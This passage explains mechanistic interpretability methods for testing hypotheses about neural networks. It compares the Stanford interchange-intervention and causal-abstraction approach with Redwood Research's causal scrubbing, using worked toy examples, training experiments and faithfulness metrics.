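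Breaking correlations can also make a network look better than it is. Suppose two parts of a network each add the same random error, either +1 or −1, to the output. The total error is always +2 or −2, so its variance is 4. If a researcher draws the two activations from different inputs, the errors cancel half the time, so the variance falls to 2. The altered network is more accurate than the original, which can hide damage the swaps do elsewhere. Redwood lists this among the ways its test can accept an incomplete hypothesis.

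Some readers wanted Redwood to also make swaps that should change the output. When one of them suggested this in the comments under Redwood's post, the reply was that it might be a good idea, but that such swaps might take the model so far off distribution that a correct hypothesis would fail. This is a reasonable worry about the Stanford test. If C held the first number, switching A from "no" to "yes" would leave D with one node that indicates a large first number and another that indicates a small one. Replacing a "yes" with another "yes" causes a milder conflict. But Redwood's method gives C an activation from any input, which can cause the same contradiction between A and C. So Redwood's choice of swaps reduces the problem for the parts that a hypothesis names, but not for the rest.

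### How the choice of ablation changes results

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the choice of ablation affects conclusions about real language models. It re-examines the circuit that Wang, Conmy, Variengien and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2. The test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains, which the paper calls faithfulness. The replacement activations come from prompts of the same form with three different names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer to carry over.

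Resampling from these prompts gave systematically lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.00001) when the researchers ablated whole nodes, but not when they ablated individual edges. Switching between ablating nodes and ablating edges also changed the score. A circuit's score therefore depends partly on the ablation method as well as on the circuit itself.

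Even within mean ablation, the score rose steadily as the average included more prompts. This fits with the lower scores for resampling, since an average over one prompt is that prompt's activation. Averaging over more prompts dilutes the details of each one, so the activation contains less that could disrupt the rest of the network. The experiments took a separate average at each position in the prompt, so the average still contains whatever the prompts have in common there, such as the presence of a name. The circuit receives this information and doesn't have to compute it. The paper suggests that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on how researchers ablate everything else.

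Li and Subramani list two further options. Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that raises the model's loss least, and Gaussian noising adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input tokens. They also describe a form of resampling that uses a paired input instead of a random one, often the same prompt with a crucial detail changed. Because little else changes, the swap tests whether an activation carries that detail. Swapping in an activation from a random input can also disturb anything else the original activation carries. The same part of a network could therefore matter in one test and not in the other.

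## The Stanford procedure: intervene on the network and the algorithm alike

The Stanford researchers make every swap twice, once in the network and once in the small program they think explains it. They can follow the program by hand, so they know how each swap should change its answer. The hypothesis passes if the network's answer changes in the same way.

### One swap, step by step

Suppose we want to check that node A in the toy network from Redwood Research represents "the first number is greater than 3". We choose (1, 2, 7) as the base input and (5, 0, 4) as the source input, and then take four steps:

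1. Run the network on (5, 0, 4) and save A's activation.
2. Run the network on (1, 2, 7), but overwrite A's activation with the saved one. B and C keep the activations they have on (1, 2, 7), and D computes the output from all three.
3. Make the matching change in the program. A' is true on (5, 0, 4), so run the program on (1, 2, 7) with A' set to true.
4. Compare the two outputs.

| Run of the program | A' | B' | D' (output) |
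|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 7) | False | False | False |
| Source input (5, 0, 4) | True | False | True |
| Base input with A' from the source input | True | False | True |

The program normally outputs false on (1, 2, 7) because neither of the first two numbers is greater than 3. With A' set to true, "A or B" is true, so the network's output should also switch from false to true. If it stays false, either A doesn't represent the check or D doesn't use it the way the hypothesis implies.

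This swap is meant to change the answer, so the hypothesis must correctly predict the new answer as well as the network's normal one. The new answer may not be the answer to either input. In the earlier adding example, the base input (1, 3, 5) adds up to 9 and the source input (4, 5, 6) to 15, but swapping the subtotal should give 14. A network that just switched to the source input's answer would output 15 and fail.

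A single match doesn't prove much; a blog post from Stanford describes it as "a piece of evidence". The hypothesis is false for the version of the toy network in which A holds the larger of the first two numbers and D checks whether A is greater than 3. This network still passes the swap above, because A's activation on (5, 0, 4) is 5 and the output becomes true. It fails when the source input is (1, 5, 0). The program's A' is false on that input, so the program still outputs false, but the activation copied into the network is again 5, so the network outputs true.

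Many swaps don't change the program's answer. If the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, swapping A' changes the answer only about 19% of the time, when B' is false on the base input and A' differs between the two inputs. A network whose output never changed when A was swapped would still agree with the program on the other 81%. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out the pairs of inputs for which the program's answer changes, which they call "impactful".

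### The condition behind the test

The swaps test whether the program is a causal abstraction of the network, so that intervening and simplifying give the same result in either order. *Causal Abstraction* writes this as an equation between the network L and the program H:

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, which includes setting its input, and L_i is the network under that intervention. As before, Solve finds the value of every variable. The function ω translates the intervention into one on the program, and τ translates the network's complete state into a state of the program. Both are built from the alignment's π functions, which map activations to values of the program's variables. This is a commuting condition, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference.

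In the example above, i sets the input to (1, 2, 7) and gives A its activation from (5, 0, 4). On the left side of the equation, we run the network and translate the result, which should give A' true, B' false and D' true. On the right side, we translate the intervention into "A' is true" and run the program, which gives the same three values. The condition covers all the program's variables, so it would fail if B' came out true, even if the output were right.

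The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω can translate, which excludes many possible interventions on a network. If a variable of the program corresponds to four neurons, an intervention has no counterpart in the program if it sets only two of them, or if it sets all four to activations that no input produces. The interventions that ω can translate are mostly interchange interventions, so the Stanford researchers can use these to test the condition.

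### Why researchers compare only the outputs

In practice, researchers use a weaker test that compares only the final outputs of the network and the program, not the variables in between. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

Intermediate variables are harder to compare than outputs because the π functions have to translate the network's activations into values of those variables. Researchers usually build the π functions from normal runs, but after a swap, the later parts of a large network often have activations that no normal run produces, so the π functions don't assign them any value. For outputs, if the network scores each possible answer, researchers can compare its highest-scoring answer with the program's.

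The weaker test can accept claims that the full condition rules out. Suppose we add a variable C' to the toy program that is true when the third number is greater than 3. Nothing else in the program uses C'. Suppose we also claim that node C represents C', but C's activation is 0 on every input. The full condition fails, because 0 would have to mean both true and false. But swapping C' never changes the program's output, and swapping C never changes the network's, so comparing outputs would never reveal that the claim is wrong.

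Researchers also rarely test every pair of inputs, because there are usually far too many. They test a random sample instead, so they may miss rare failures.

### A network small enough to check completely

*Causal Abstraction* includes an example task, hierarchical equality, for which the full condition can be checked on every case. The input is two pairs of objects, and each object is a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, two pentagons followed by two triangles give true, and two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square give false.

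The program has two intermediate variables. Y1 records whether the first pair matches, Y2 records whether the second pair matches, and the output is true if Y1 and Y2 are equal.

The researchers chose the network's weights by hand so that it follows this program. Each shape has a code of two numbers, such as (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon and (−0.812, 0.456) for a square, so the four objects take up eight input neurons. Four of the eight neurons in the next layer hold the differences between the codes of the first two objects. If the objects match, all four are zero. If they are a pentagon and a square, two hold 0.824 and 0.757, and the other two hold zero. The layer's remaining four neurons do the same for the second pair.

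Let p be the sum of the four neurons for the first pair and q the sum for the second pair. The rest of the network computes

|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q)

where ε is a very small positive number. The result is positive only if exactly one of the pairs matches, which is when the answer should be false.

The alignment assigns the first four of these neurons to Y1 and the other four to Y2. A mismatched pair can produce six activation patterns, one for each ordered choice of two different shapes, and the alignment treats all six as "false". The hypothesis therefore implies that the network's answer never depends on which two shapes a mismatched pair contains.

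In one swap, the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle). Both answers are false, since each input has exactly one matching pair. If we replace the second pair's four activations in the base run with those from the source run, both pairs match, and the answer should be true. The network does output true, even though it outputs false on both original inputs.

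Four objects, each with one of three shapes, make 3⁴ = 81 inputs. For each of Y1 and Y2, there are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base input and a source input for a swap. In 2,916 of these, the variable differs between the two inputs, so the program's answer should change. Swapping Y1 and Y2 at once from separate sources requires a base input and two source inputs, which makes 81³ = 531,441 combinations. The Stanford researchers confirmed in code that the full condition holds for all of these interventions, including for the intermediate variables.

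This is the best result the method can give, but the researchers knew where to look because they had built the network. It is not obvious from a trained network's weights whether the network follows the program. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a version of the task with randomly generated objects and found an alignment with 100% agreement between the outputs. To find it, they had to let each variable correspond to a combination of neurons instead of a separate group of them.

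### From one variable at a time to several

The early Stanford experiments changed only one intermediate variable at a time. In the main experiment in the 2021 paper, the task was to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The high-level model was a tree that works out how matching words relate, then how the phrases containing them relate, and finally how the sentences relate.

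Geiger and colleagues tested each step of this tree separately. For each one, they wrote a reduced program that kept only that step's result as an intermediate variable and computed everything else directly from the input. They compared two networks, one based on the pretrained language model BERT and the other on an older design called an LSTM. The BERT network got about 88% of a difficult test set right, and the LSTM got 46%.

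For each step and each candidate location in a network, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried all million ordered pairs of them as base and source. They didn't expect the program to match on every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked in both directions, and required the group to include at least one impactful pair. They found a sizeable group for almost every step in the BERT network, but the groups in the LSTM were much smaller.

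For the relation between the object phrases, such as "bread" and "stale bread", the best location was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Probes found this relation at nearly every location the researchers tried, but the swaps worked at only a few. So the network seemed to use the relation in only a few of the places where it was available.

Testing each step of the toy network separately would take two reduced programs. The one for A' would compute "A' or the second number is greater than 3", without specifying where the network checks the second number, and the one for B' would be similar. Neither test changes A and B together, so a larger program can pass all its one-variable tests and still be wrong about how the network combines the variables.

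On the input (5, 6, 7), both checks are true, so replacing only A or only B with a false value should leave the answer true. If we take A from (1, 2, 9) and B from (0, 3, 1), both checks become false, and so should the answer. On this input, we therefore have to replace both nodes to test whether the network's output depends on them together.

The commuting condition covers interventions on several variables, and the definitions in the 2023 and 2025 papers allow any number of source inputs. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions on neural networks, can insert activations from several sources into a single base run. But every extra source multiplies the number of possible tests by the number of inputs. With 1,000 sentences, there are a million ways to choose a base and one source, and a billion to choose a base and two sources, so researchers have to rely even more on random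 samples.

### Training a network to pass the test

Interchange intervention training turns the same comparison into a training objective, with the program's answer after a swap as the correct label for the network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, add up the network's errors over pairs of base and source inputs. For one variable V, the loss is

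Σ Loss(H(b; V ← s), L(b; Π_V ← s))

where the sum runs over base inputs b and source inputs s. H(b; V ← s) is the program's output on b when V has its value from s, and L(b; Π_V ← s) is the network's output on b when the neurons aligned with V have their activations from s.

Training adjusts the network's weights by working backwards from the error at the output. This process continues into the source run through the swapped neurons, because their activations came from that run, and into the base run through the neurons that the researchers didn't swap. Weights below the swap can therefore receive an adjustment from each run.

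If this loss is zero, the network and the program agree after every swap of V. They can also agree when the loss is above zero, since a network can pick the right answer while giving it a probability below 1.

Geiger and colleagues show how this works in a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two intermediate neurons:

- H₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- H₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

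The network outputs true if H₁ + H₂ − 1 is positive, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that H₁ represents x₁ and H₂ represents x₂.

With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source input, swapping H₁ makes the program combine a true x₁ with a true x₂ and output true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, subtracts 1, and gets −0.05, so it outputs false. It gets the normal input (1, 1) right only because each neuron also receives a small contribution of 0.05 from the other input. Across both neurons, the program and network disagree on 6 of the 32 possible swaps. After one training step on the swap above, the network still gets all four inputs right and agrees with the program on all 32 swaps.

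### An experiment with handwritten digits

The researchers also tried the method on larger networks. In one task, each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the others the network should report. A digit from 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The program has a variable for each of the four digits and outputs the one that the top left digit points to.

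The training images left out certain digits in certain places. For example, the top right digit was never a 1, 2 or 3. The researchers could therefore check whether a network had learned the general rule or only the cases it saw. The network was ResNet18, a standard design for image recognition, and the researchers aligned each digit's variable with the corresponding quarter of an early layer.

They compared several kinds of training. Multi-task training also teaches the network to make each digit readable from its quarter of the layer, without any swaps. Data augmentation pastes a digit from one image into another, so it changes the input and not the activations.

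| Training | Correct answers on test images | Agreement with the program after swaps, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange intervention and multi-task training | 96.01% | 96.64% |

All of these networks got more than 99% of the training images right. Multi-task training made the digits easier to read from the activations but didn't help the network with new combinations.

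The results for interchange intervention training depend on an extra step, in which the researchers also moved activations between positions, for instance from the bottom left digit to the top right. Without this step, the network got only 0.09% of the test images right, probably because ordinary swaps always take the top right digit from another training image, and no training image has a 1, 2 or 3 there. Moving activations between positions trains the network on the missing cases. Data augmentation does the same with the images themselves and comes within about three points of interchange intervention training, so much of the gain in accuracy may come from the new combinations and not from intervening inside the network.

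The difference is clearer in a third experiment, on the kind of sentence pairs described earlier. Data augmentation gave a BERT model almost perfect accuracy, but the model rarely agreed with the program after swaps. Interchange intervention training brought both measures close to 100%. More varied data may therefore work just as well for someone who only wants correct answers, but training with swaps is more useful for someone who wants to rely on the program as an explanation of the network.

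Researchers still have to choose a suitable alignment. In the digit experiment, each quarter of the layer had to be directly above its own digit, and aligning the variables with layers closer to the output didn't work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different alignments can produce different results.

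## Causal scrubbing: replace everything the hypothesis says can be replaced

The Stanford researchers learn the most from swaps that should change the network's answer. Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that shouldn't matter. For example, if the hypothesis about the toy network is right, swapping A's activation on (5, 6, 7) for its activation on (8, 0, 4) shouldn't affect how well the network predicts the labels. Most hypotheses imply a huge number of such swaps. Causal scrubbing makes as many of them as it can in a single run, and a change in performance counts against the hypothesis.

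Redwood's researchers also use the program differently. They run it on ordinary inputs, without intervening on it, to find which inputs give a variable the same value and therefore which activations they can exchange. They then compare the altered network with the intact network, not with the program.

### A list of forbidden swaps

Redwood Research thinks of a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", a list of swaps that might damage the network's performance. For the toy network, the list forbids replacing A's activation with one from an input whose first number is on the other side of 3, or B's with one from an input whose second number is on the other side of 3. Causal scrubbing makes every other swap. C's activation can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that feed into A and the first and third that feed into B.

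A vaguer hypothesis allows fewer swaps. Suppose someone claims only that the output depends on whether either of the first two numbers is greater than 3, without specifying how the network computes this. Then the only harmless swap is to replace the whole output with the output on another input that gives the same answer to that question. Splitting the claim into A', B' and D' adds all the swaps in the last paragraph.

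Redwood's researchers use causal scrubbing to refine their hypotheses. They start with a broad one, add a detail, and run the test again. If performance drops, they look for a mistake in the new detail.

### The algorithm

Whenever the algorithm needs an activation, it finds all the inputs whose activations should do equally well and picks one of them at random. It then does the same for everything that goes into computing that activation. In simplified code:

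```
scrub(variable, ref):
    node = the network node that matches variable
    if node is an input:
        return its value on ref
    other = a random input from the dataset
    for each parent of node:
        if parent matches a variable p that feeds into variable:
            new = a random input that gives p the same value as ref does
            value[parent] = scrub(p, new)
        else:
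            value[parent] = the activation of parent on other
    return the activation of node, computed from value
```

The function takes a variable of the program and a reference input, and returns an activation that should mean the same as the node's normal activation on that input. To do this, it needs a value for each of the node's parents, which are the nodes with an edge into it.

A parent is important if the hypothesis matches it with a variable that feeds into the current one. For each important parent, the algorithm picks a new input that gives that parent's variable the same value as the reference input does. It then calls itself with the new input as the reference, so the parent's activation comes from a run that has already had its own swaps, not from an ordinary run on the new input.

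All the other parents are unimportant. For each node, the algorithm picks a separate random input and sets all the node's unimportant parents to their activations on that input. The recursion ends when it reaches the network's input.

The new input has to agree on the parent's variable, not on the variable of the node itself. For example, D' is true on both (1, 8, 0) and (9, 2, 0). If inputs only had to agree on D', A's activation could come from (1, 8, 0), where A' is false, and B's from (9, 2, 0), where B' is false. D would then receive false from both and output false, and the test would reject a correct hypothesis. The code in the earlier draft by Chan and colleagues contains this error, although the accompanying explanation is correct.

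To test a whole hypothesis, researchers pick a reference input at random, call the function on the program's output, and repeat this many times. The average result, usually an average loss, is the scrubbed expectation. They compare it with the intact network's average and turn the difference into a score.

### One run on the toy network

Suppose we call the function on D' with the reference input (5, 6, 7). Both checks are true on this input, so the hypothesis implies that D should output true. The algorithm needs activations for A, B and C.

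Because A is important, the algorithm picks a new input whose first number is greater than 3, say (8, 0, 4), and calls itself on A'. A's parents are the three numbers of the input. Only the first is important, and it must match the new input exactly, so it is 8. The second and third come from a random input, say (1, 9, 2). A therefore computes its activation on (8, 9, 2), which might not be in the dataset.

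The same steps give B an input of (2, 7, 6). C is unimportant, so its activation comes from a single random input, (3, 1, 9), without any recursion.

| Numbers | Used by | Taken from | Condition on that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | (8, 0, 4) | First number greater than 3, as in (5, 6, 7) |
| 9 and 2 | A | (1, 9, 2) | None |
| 7 | B | (0, 7, 5) | Second number greater than 3, as in (5, 6, 7) |
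| 2 and 6 | B | (2, 4, 6) | None |
| 3, 1 and 9 | C | (3, 1, 9) | None |

D now combines A's activation on (8, 9, 2), B's on (2, 7, 6) and C's on (3, 1, 9). If the hypothesis is right, the result is still true. None of these nine numbers came from the reference input (5, 6, 7), and the 7 and 6 in B's input match it only by coincidence. The replacements preserve only the fact that the reference input passes both checks.

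A full test starts one step later in the network, at the loss. The loss depends on D's output and the label, and both are important. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7) with the label true, the algorithm keeps the label but picks a new input for D, which only has to give the same value of D'. It might pick (1, 8, 2), where the first check fails and the second passes. The recursion then gives A an input whose first number is 3 or less and B an input whose second number is greater than 3. So the test covers both the claim that A and B perform the checks and the claim that D only needs one of them to pass.

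Causal scrubbing can also show that the hypothesis leaves something out. Suppose a few inputs with small first and second numbers have the label true, against the "A or B" rule, and the network gets them right because C detects them. In the scrubbed run, C's activation comes from an unrelated input, so D almost always outputs false for these examples and the loss goes up.

### Catching a wrong hypothesis

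Suppose again that A holds the larger of the first two numbers and D checks whether A is greater than 3, so the hypothesis is false although every output is right. On the reference input (1, 2, 9), both checks fail. Scrubbing gives A a small first number, say 0, and a random second number, say 8. A then holds 8, so D outputs true when it should output false.

The opposite mistake also happens. On (1, 6, 2), only the second check passes. A again receives a small first number. If its random second number is also small, D outputs false instead of true, because D ignores B. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, about 19% of the scrubbed runs give the wrong answer.

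Swaps inside A's input matter most when parts of the data are correlated. Suppose the first two numbers are equal in every input in the dataset, and A really checks the second number. Copying A's whole activation from another input would never show this, because whenever the first number is greater than 3, so is the second. But causal scrubbing takes the two numbers from different inputs. With (2, 2, 7) as the reference input, A might receive a 1 from one input and an 8 and a 5 from another. On (1, 8, 5), A outputs "yes" because of the 8, so D outputs true instead of false.

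This is also why *Causal Abstraction* treats causal scrubbing as an unusual kind of circuit analysis. Redwood's algorithm intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit.

Someone from Redwood later asked, in a comment on the post, whether the team could have done something simpler than "this whole recursive algorithm", and concluded that it probably couldn't have. The team wanted a single number for an entire explanation, and the commenter didn't see how to get one without applying all the interventions at the same time.

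### Treeification

Causal scrubbing sometimes needs a node to have two different activations in the same run. Take a small graph with an input X and three other nodes:

- P = 2X
- Q = X + P
- R = P + Q, which is the output

If X is 1, then P is 2, Q is 3 and R is 5. The graph has three paths from input to output: X–P–R, X–P–Q–R and X–Q–R.

Let x be the base input, and suppose we copy activations from clean runs on other inputs. If we replace P with its activation on s, Q changes as well, and R becomes 2s + (x + 2s) = x + 4s. If we replace P with its activation on s and Q with its activation on t, R becomes 2s + 3t. R no longer depends on x, because P and Q are its only parents. Whichever activations we replace, the output depends on at most two inputs.

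Treeification rewrites the graph so that every path has its own copy of the nodes and of the input. P now has one copy that feeds into R and another that feeds into Q. If the three paths start from x₁, x₂ and x₃, the output is

R = 2x₁ + (x₃ + 2x₂)

With the inputs 1, 10 and 100, R is 122. When all three inputs equal x, the formula reduces to 5x, as in the original graph, so treeification doesn't change what the network computes on ordinary inputs.

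The extra copies let researchers test claims about particular connections. Suppose a researcher claims that P matters to Q but that P's direct connection to R doesn't matter. The copy of P that feeds into R can then come from any input, while the copy that feeds into Q has to come from an input that agrees on P's variable. Overwriting P in the original graph would change what both Q and R receive.

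A tree also makes the swaps simpler to describe. Replacing an activation has the same effect as replacing all the inputs on the paths that lead into it, so there is no need to overwrite anything inside the treeified network. Causal scrubbing runs that network normally with a different input at the start of each path. The nine numbers in the table above are the starting points of the toy network's nine paths. In practice, the tree could be enormous, so the algorithm follows one path at a time through the original network instead of building the tree. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* also describes the method as resampling ablation on the treeified model.

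Redwood combined 51 inputs for the parentheses network, using four for each of two attention heads and 42 for a third head, which attends to every position in the sequence. The last input supplied everything at the final step that was unimportant under the hypothesis.

### How random the swaps are

Many procedures could make swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. For example, a procedure could change only one activation per run, or take replacements only from inputs that resemble the reference input. Chan and colleagues prove that their algorithm is, in a precise sense, the most random procedure consistent with the hypothesis.

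The proof treats important and unimportant nodes alike. Chan and colleagues first combine all the unimportant parents of a node into one, so that these still share a random input, as they do in the algorithm. Then, for every unimportant part of the network, they add a variable to the program that has the same value on every input. The rule for important parents is to pick a random input that gives the corresponding variable the same value. Every input does this for the added variables, so the same rule lets the algorithm pick any input for unimportant parents.

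The first result, Lemma 1, concerns the values that each variable of the program receives. Over many runs on the scrambled inputs, D' receives each combination of A' and B' as often as it does on normal inputs. With random digits, both checks pass 36% of the time, only the first passes 24%, only the second 24%, and neither 16%, and scrubbing does not change these figures. If the two checks always agreed in the dataset, they would always agree in the scrubbed runs too.

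The proof follows the algorithm from the output towards the inputs and shows that every input it picks is, taken by itself, an ordinary random draw from the dataset. This is true of the first reference input by definition. The algorithm then picks the next input at random from the group of inputs that give the parent's variable the same value as the reference input does. In the toy example, 600 of the 1,000 possible inputs have a first number greater than 3. The reference input falls in this group with probability 0.6, and each member then has a 1 in 600 chance of being picked, which makes 1 in 1,000 overall. Every input is therefore equally likely to be picked, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The values reaching a variable match those on a single input drawn this way, so they occur together as often as they do on the dataset.

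The second result, Theorem 2, is that causal scrubbing has the highest entropy of all the ways of choosing inputs for the tree that satisfy Lemma 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable a random choice is, so this means causal scrubbing introduces no relationships between the inputs except those the hypothesis requires.

Chan and colleagues prove this by working backwards through the tree one node at a time. Call a node's output y, the values that feed into it x, and everything on the other branches z. Because x determines y, the entropies satisfy

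H(x, z) = H(x) + H(y, z) − H(y) − I(x; z | y)

Here H is entropy, and the last term measures how much x and z still reveal about each other once y is known. Lemma 1 fixes H(x) and H(y), and the previous step of the proof showed that H(y, z) is as large as it can be. So the total is largest when the last term is zero. Causal scrubbing makes it zero because the algorithm chooses the values on each branch using only what that branch has to agree on. If the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is on a computer, only one distribution reaches this maximum.

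In a normal run of the toy network, three random digits with a thousand possible values determine all nine numbers at the starts of the paths. If we ignore the label, scrubbed runs can produce all billion combinations of nine digits with equal probability. The label then restores the one connection that the hypothesis requires, between D' and the right answer.

Chan and colleagues also work out how this freedom depends on the hypothesis. The entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the program's output plus all the information that the program's variables discard. A' reduces a digit to a yes or a no, so it discards a lot and leaves far more inputs to choose from than a variable that recorded the exact digit would.

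I find this the clearest statement of what causal scrubbing adds to swapping activations. The Stanford condition covers every interchange intervention, so researchers have to decide which to sample. Redwood's theorem gives a reason for one choice. It doesn't guarantee that a correct hypothesis will pass, because the theorem is about inputs and the program's variables, and a real network may perform badly on combinations of activations that it never normally produces.

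### The cost of a run

Treeification can make causal scrubbing very slow. Suppose a hypothesis has several variables between the input and the output, and each feeds into all the later ones, as components do in a transformer. A path can then go through any subset of the variables, so ten variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million.

The algorithm stops as soon as it reaches an unimportant node and copies that node's activation from a normal run, so the compute it needs depends mostly on the size of the hypothesis. Testing a hypothesis with a few variables in a chain takes little compute, even in a large network. But according to a reply to a reader's question under Redwood's post, the running time could, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Redwood had already tried several times to fix this.

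*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls causal scrubbing impractical for "somewhat complicated" hypotheses for the same reason. The paper introduces ACDC, an algorithm inspired by causal scrubbing that searches for circuits automatically. It goes through a network's connections and removes each one if the resulting hypothesis isn't much worse by the standard of causal scrubbing.

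ACDC avoids most of the compute by considering only a small class of hypotheses, those that specify which connections matter but not what information the nodes carry. The paper suggests using ACDC for a first, coarse search and then causal scrubbing to check a more detailed explanation. That seems sensible, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to test a detailed explanation of a large model.

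One could also follow only a random sample of the paths. This would save time, but it's unclear how much of the extra strictness from treeification would remain.

A single Stanford swap takes much less compute, since it needs one run of the network for each source input and one for the base input. The Stanford researchers save time by sampling these swaps, while Redwood tries to make as many as possible in each run.

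### When no other input agrees

The algorithm can only pick inputs that are in the dataset. In Redwood's earlier example of text with particular names at particular positions, no other input agrees with the reference input. The reference input always agrees with itself, so the algorithm picks it again without reporting an error, and the swap changes nothing.

The hypothesis can then do well because the algorithm never tested that part of it. This is more likely for hypotheses with very detailed variables, since fewer inputs share the same value. Anyone reporting a good result should probably also report how often the algorithm found a different input to use.

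Redwood says the problem goes away if researchers have another way to produce inputs with the required property. For sentences about names, they could write a template and fill in the rest at random. This is harder for ordinary text from the web, where it may not be clear what else has to stay the same.

### Values that are nearly equal

The algorithm also requires the two values to be exactly equal, which suits yes-or-no variables but not quantities. The parentheses network appears to track the proportion of parentheses that are open. This proportion is about 0.513 in a string of 39 parentheses with 20 open, and about 0.514 in a string of 37 with 19 open. If a node represents this proportion, exchanging its activations on the two strings should make almost no difference, but causal scrubbing doesn't allow the swap because the proportions aren't equal.

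Researchers could round the proportions, but that would change the hypothesis. Two strings with proportions of 0.49 and 0.50 might end up in the same group, although only the second can be balanced.

Redwood admits that its approach is inconsistent here. It is as strict as possible about which swaps to make, but in practice it accepts hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance. If some loss of performance is acceptable, it's hard to see why a swap between 0.513 and 0.514 should be ruled out.

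The team experimented with a generalised causal scrubbing algorithm in which a hypothesis gives a probability for each swap. Activations with similar values could replace each other often, and those with very different values rarely or never. The possible hypotheses would form a continuous range, so researchers could search them with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which makes many small adjustments that each improve the score.

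Redwood hadn't finished this version when it published the post. One unsolved problem was how to combine two hypotheses. In the original algorithm, the combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both hypotheses do. With probabilities, there are several ways to combine them, and the team couldn't tell which was most principled.

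## How each method scores an imperfect explanation

Researchers rarely find an explanation that fits a trained network exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines faithfulness as a matter of degree, and each method scores that degree with a number. The two scores can differ widely, even for the same explanation of the same network.

### The largest group of inputs without a failure

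The full Stanford condition allows no failures, so in their 2021 experiment with BERT and an LSTM, Geiger and colleagues measured the largest group of inputs whose swaps all worked. They built a graph with one point for each input and joined two inputs if the swaps between them worked in both directions. The score is the share of all inputs that belong to the largest clique, which is the largest set of points that are all joined to one another.

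Suppose again that node A of the toy network holds the larger of the first two numbers, D checks whether A is greater than 3, and the hypothesis is that A represents "the first number is greater than 3". The table shows whether the network and the program agree after A is swapped. It leaves out the third number because it has no effect.

| Base input | Source (5, 0) | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 5) | Source (6, 7) |
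|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | Agree | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| (0, 0) | Agree | Agree | Differ | Agree |
| (1, 5) | Agree | Differ | Agree | Agree |
| (6, 7) | Agree | Differ | Agree | Agree |

The network and the explanation agree after 12 of the 16 swaps, or 75%. But any group of three inputs includes at least one swap after which they disagree, so the largest clique has two of the four inputs and the clique score is 50%.

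A clique must include at least one impactful pair, but this is a fairly weak safeguard against networks that never use A, because one impactful pair is enough for a clique of any size.

The training examples in that experiment were the smallest set from which a simple symbolic model could work out the rest, so memorising them wasn't enough. Both networks got more than 99% of the training examples right and differed only on the test. BERT scored 88.50% there, which also beat the 80.21% of a tree-shaped network designed for this task.

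The researchers concluded from the sizes of the cliques that BERT partly follows the program and that the weaker models don't. They can say that BERT computes the relation between two phrases and uses it to answer, but only for the inputs in a clique. They searched for a separate clique for each step, so an input might be in the clique for one step but not for another.

Geiger and colleagues later predicted that BERT would solve the task perfectly if they taught it to represent these relations fully, which led to the training experiment described earlier. Redwood responds to a low score by changing the hypothesis instead of the network.

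### Interchange intervention accuracy

Later Stanford papers mostly use the simpler interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the 75% in the table above. These papers include *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which looks for causal mechanisms in the language model Alpaca.

*Causal Abstraction* treats IIA as one way of measuring an approximate abstraction. The general formula is

S over i ∼ P of Sim(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))

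The two terms inside Sim are the two sides of the commuting condition. The researcher has to choose three things:

- Sim measures how similar the two states are.
- P is a probability distribution that determines how often each intervention i comes up.
- S is a statistic that turns all the similarities into one number.

For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, P makes every swap in the test equally likely, and S is the average. S could instead be the minimum, which measures the worst case. If Sim compared all the variables, a minimum of 1 would mean the full condition holds for every intervention in the test. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a survey, argues that the right standard of faithfulness depends on the context and that this framework lets researchers adjust it.

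The choice of P can matter a lot. Suppose the inputs to the toy network are random digits, so each number is greater than 3 with probability 0.6. In the network where A holds the larger number, a swap of A fails if the first number in the source is 3 or less and exactly one of the two second numbers, in the base and in the source, is greater than 3. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.48, or 19.2%, so the IIA is 80.8%.

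A network that gets every answer right without using A at all has the same IIA, although the hypothesis is much further from the truth.

| | All swaps | Only impactful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A holds the larger number | 80.8% | 70% |
| The network doesn't use A | 80.8% | 0% |

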